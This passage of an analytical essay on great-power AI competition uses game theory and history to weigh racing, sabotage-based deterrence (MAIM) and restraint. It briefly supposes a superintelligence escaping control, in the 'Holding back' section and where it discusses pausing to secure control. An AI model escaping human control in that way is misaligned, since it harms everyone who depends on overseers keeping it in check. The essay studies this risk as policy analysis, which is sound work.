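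Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for five years. War would give the winner the whole territory and cost each side 10. The follower would have a 40 percent chance of winning today, so war is worth 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to the follower and 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 to the leader. Together that is 480, less than the 500 the territory yields, so a deal could leave both better off than war. If the follower received 40 a year, for example, it would get 200 and the leader 300.

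Now suppose the leader is about to pull ahead, and from next year the follower would have only a 5 percent chance of winning a war. War over the remaining four years would then be worth 0.05 × 400 − 10, or 10, to the follower, so the leader would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the leader gave up the entire 100 this year, the follower could expect only 110 in total, so it would do better to fight now for 190.

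Both states would still prefer to split the income 40–60 every year, but the leader can't commit to keep paying once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that several of Fearon's explanations share this mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power makes promises worthless. In the example, the follower prefers war only if its chances fall below 25 percent within a year. A slower decline would leave time for concessions. If war cost each side more than 100, the follower would accept a generous payment this year instead of fighting.

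The follower could also try sabotage. If secretly damaging the leader's project kept the follower's own chances at 40 percent, it could count on at least 150 over the last four years instead of 10, without fighting a war. It would therefore accept considerable risks to sabotage the project.

The commitment problem gives whichever side expects to lose ground a reason to attack. That side is the follower when a lead is growing and the leader when a lead is about to disappear.

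### Why the United States didn't use its monopoly

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had a lead that it was about to lose, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb. The commitment problem seems to predict that the United States would start a preventive war, but it did not.

According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. They also didn't want to start another war so soon or be seen as the aggressor. In the bargaining example, these all raise the cost of war. The expected loss may also have seemed smaller and more distant than it looks in hindsight. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and a Soviet bomb would end the monopoly without leaving the United States defenceless.

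This case is strong evidence that a temporary lead in weapons doesn't automatically lead to domination, and that expecting to lose a lead isn't enough to cause a war. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. A state that expected permanent subjugation would have more reason to attack than the United States had in 1948, and a cyberattack on a data centre would be much easier to order than a nuclear strike on cities.

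### Racing to secure the lead

Aschenbrenner sees the danger of falling behind as the main reason to race, but he also argues that a lead would make superintelligence safer. A two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, while a two-month lead would leave it no time to spare. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other caught up. He would instead follow the example of nuclear weapons, where the United States used its strength to support a system that discouraged other countries from acquiring them.

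The main objection to racing for a decisive lead is that it may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Rivals would then have good reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. Successful spying would let them keep up and narrow the lead, but if spying failed, they might attack the project. In one war game they cite, the states in second place regularly started direct military conflicts.

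A six-month pause would also use up the whole American lead in released models, since the best Chinese model is about five months behind. Aschenbrenner proposes extending the lead by protecting American laboratories against theft. That could allow more time for safety work, but a longer lead would also give China more reason to interfere.

### Deterring a breakaway by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this urge to interfere into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state considering an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks, and so would hold back. One proposed red line is fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of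 AI systems develop their successors without people.

The strongest argument for MAIM is that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anybody plans for it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed warnings, inspections and gradual steps would make sabotage less likely to start a war. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't require the victim to retaliate or even to know who attacked. It doesn't have to prevent superintelligence forever, as long as it gives states time to negotiate something better.

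Most critics doubt that states could monitor or enforce the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI's share of research grows gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this, since people still took part in research that AI was already speeding up. METR also had internal data, and a foreign government would need spies to get similar information.

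MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them.

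A delay may still be enough to keep a gap from growing. If the leader is five months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the follower catches up. But if the leader retaliates and delays the follower by six months too, the original gap returns. Threatening a delay is also less likely to deter a state that hopes for world domination or fears that its rival will achieve it. MIRI concludes that an effective threat might have to include wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war. It would prefer a red line that is easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

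Better defences could make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI made data centres resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, missile strikes might be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence could then start a war by carrying out that threat.

### Holding back

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions used to justify an AI race are reasons not to race. A decisive advantage would require extremely rapid progress, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and any AI able to defeat a superpower's army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Even if the leader kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

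This changes the game that states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The table shows one state's gain in three versions of the game. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes its own better option.

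| Version | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Racing is always better |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing is never worse |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

In Katzke and Futerman's printed table, the state that holds back alone gets 2 and the state that races alone gets 0. This contradicts their description, so the values are swapped here. With these numbers, even a rather unreliable inspection system would be enough.

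Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for a shared race because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still at least as good as holding back in every case, and better if there is any chance that the rival races. For a state to do better by holding back, the payoffs must change further, for example through penalties for racing or benefits from cooperation, and they recommend both. If the payoff for racing alone were only 2, a state that was more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back would do better by holding back too.

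The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad governments think racing would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it would choose to build because that is the smaller risk. An agreement could change that choice only if it cut the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

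The main argument against restraint is Aschenbrenner's objection that a state could quickly break out of a treaty. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other states could easily observe and tell apart from civilian ones. This answer is less convincing now that AI companies are buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power to serve customers. Inspectors could see the buildings, but they would also have to find out what the computers inside were doing. States may refuse to let them, because such inspections can reveal other secrets.

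Still, racing does nothing to solve the commitment problem, while an agreement both sides could check would at least reduce it. When two states are close in capability and both fear losing control, restraint seems the best of the three strategies if they can verify it. If they can't, each may prefer the risks of racing to the risk of being deceived.

### Making a lead matter less

States can also try to reduce what a leader would gain, which amounts to lowering r in the contest function. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident their weapons would survive an attack.

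Such preparations reduce the reward for a first strike, and a follower can make many of them without matching the leader's AI. But launchers that move faster have more accidents, and officers with authority to fire on their own might do so by mistake. Pimpale also warns that if the leader's costs fall far enough, the follower could spend more to build each new launcher than the leader spends to destroy it. More secure forces would then give the follower time, but it would still have to narrow the gap in AI or reach an agreement before the leader could overcome those forces.
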